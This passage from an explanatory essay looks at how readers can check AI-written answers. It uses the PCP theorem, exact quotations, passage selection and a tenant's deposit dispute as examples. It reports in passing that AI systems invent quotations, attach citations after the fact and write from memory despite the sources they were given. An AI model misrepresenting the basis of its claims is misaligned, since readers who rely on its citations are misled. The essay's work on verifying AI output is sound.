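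The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but a reader who wants to know why it is true still has to judge the written argument. A citation added after the fact has a similar limit.

### Spreading an error through the whole proof

The kernel has to read every step of a proof. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that a checker can read far less. A computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small number of bits at random places, and that number stays the same however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, any attempted proof fails at least half the time, so the chance that one survives 20 separate tests is less than one in a million.

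A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose a proof is a string of 0s and 1s, and it is valid if it obeys 1,000 rules. Each rule requires a particular group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. If the proof breaks one rule, a checker who tests a single rule at random has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing. The rewriting changes that:

1. **Rewrite the proof.** The author lists every possible group of bits and records whether each contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Changing one bit of the original proof now changes half of the list, because half of all groups include that bit.
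2. **Test the list.** The author might cheat by writing a list that doesn't come from any string of bits. The checker therefore reads the entries for two random groups, which determine the entry for a third group, made up of the bits that are in exactly one of the two. If the third entry is wrong, the list fails. A list that differs from every honest list in a tenth of its entries fails at least a tenth of the time.
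3. **Test the rules together.** The checker tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 rules and combines the chosen ones. Together they amount to one rule about one group of bits, so the checker can look up the answer in the list. (A full version reads a few more entries, in case the author falsified that one.) If the proof breaks even one of the 1,000 rules, the combined rule fails half the time.

This version isn't practical, since a 20-bit proof would need a list of about a million entries. It also doesn't cover rules that involve multiplication, which real proofs need. The full theorem deals with both problems by using a rewritten proof that grows much more slowly.

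In ordinary prose, by contrast, an error can be confined to one sentence. If the deposit answer is wrong only about when the 30 days begin, its other 19 statements are the same as in a correct answer, and checking three of the 20 at random misses the error 85% of the time. Checking three random combinations of rules would miss a broken rule one time in eight, whether there were 20 rules or 20 million.

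Nobody can rewrite the deposit answer this way, because no list of formal rules defines a valid legal argument. Even if one existed, the test would show only that the conclusion followed from the premises, not that the premises matched the statute.

A writer can still make an answer somewhat easier to check by including figures that have to agree with each other. For example, Kim and colleagues' chatbot gave populations for Brazil and South America that contradicted its own claim about them. Without the figures, the error would not have been visible.

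### Quotations and selected passages

For most prose, an exact quotation is the closest thing to a certificate. If an answer quotes a sentence and gives its place in the source, software can compare the two letter by letter, without an AI judge. This would catch invented quotations like those Hagar and colleagues found. The reader can then go straight to the sentence and judge whether it supports the claim.

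Few systems have worked this way. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on AI-written text with references, most of them published in 2023 and 2024. Three quarters of the papers were about citations and 13% were about quotations. When the systems cited text, they mostly pointed to a whole document (43% of papers) or a paragraph (40%), and rarely to a sentence (12%).

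An exact quotation can still mislead if the judge is only summarising one side's argument, so the tenant needs to read at least the paragraphs before and after.

Another method first selects passages from the sources, then has the model write each sentence from one or two of them and cite those. Each citation therefore shows which passages the model was given for that sentence. In the review by Schreieder and colleagues, 18% of the methods that used outside sources instead wrote the answer first and looked for evidence afterwards.

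Selecting passages before writing makes after-the-fact citations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Abbas and colleagues found that the model can still write from memory. The gains may also be modest. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages, the share of properly supported sentences rose by only about five percentage points.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only the three most relevant paragraphs of an article judged each claim 28% faster than people who saw the whole article, and about as accurately overall. But if exactly 30% of the claims were wrong, the averages imply that people with the paragraphs wrongly rejected about 16% of the correct claims, compared with about 9% for people with the article. Perhaps the support for some claims was in paragraphs they weren't shown. A reader who finds a quotation unconvincing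 should therefore look at the rest of the source before rejecting the claim.

These articles were also fairly quick to read. A quotation might save more time when the source is a 40-page court decision, but the experiment didn't test that.

### The deposit answer, rebuilt

Suppose the tenant's answer used these methods wherever it could:

| Part of the answer | What settles it | What stays open |
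|---|---|---|
| The list came 41 days after the return of the keys | The two dates and a subtraction | Whether the 30 days start then |
| The 30-day limit and its starting point | The current statute's own words | Whether another section makes an exception |
| The forfeiture rule | The paragraph in which the court gives its ruling | Whether a later court overruled it |
| The landlord must return everything | Nothing this simple | Whether the other parts are enough to prove it |

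The biggest improvement is in the second row. If the quoted sentence gives the landlord 30 days "from receipt of the tenant's forwarding address", the tenant will see at once that the answer counts from the wrong date, and that error alone invalidates the conclusion.

Software could check part of the reasoning. The answer could state formally that a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits every deduction, that this landlord missed it, and that the landlord therefore owes the full deposit. A computer would confirm that the last statement follows from the other two. But it would also confirm this if the answer had defined "missed the deadline" by counting the days from the wrong event, just as Lean can accept a proof of a misstated theorem. Mathematicians fix the axioms and definitions before the proof starts, whereas much of the disagreement in a legal dispute is over what the terms mean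 and whether the facts fit them.

Checking the quotations also doesn't show whether the system chose its sources fairly. Even if every quotation is exact and every decision real, the system could have picked only cases that tenants won. The answer could list the other decisions its search returned, which would show some of what it left out, but not the decisions the search never found.

Under the earlier assumptions about time, checking the AI answer took 38 minutes, including 15 to read the 2014 decision. If a quotation cut that reading to 5 minutes, the total would fall to 28. The tenant would still need 6 minutes to read the statute's section on deposits, since an exception may appear outside the quoted sentence. The tenant would also need 10 minutes to search for later cases, because no quotation from a 2014 decision can show that a higher court overruled it in 2019.
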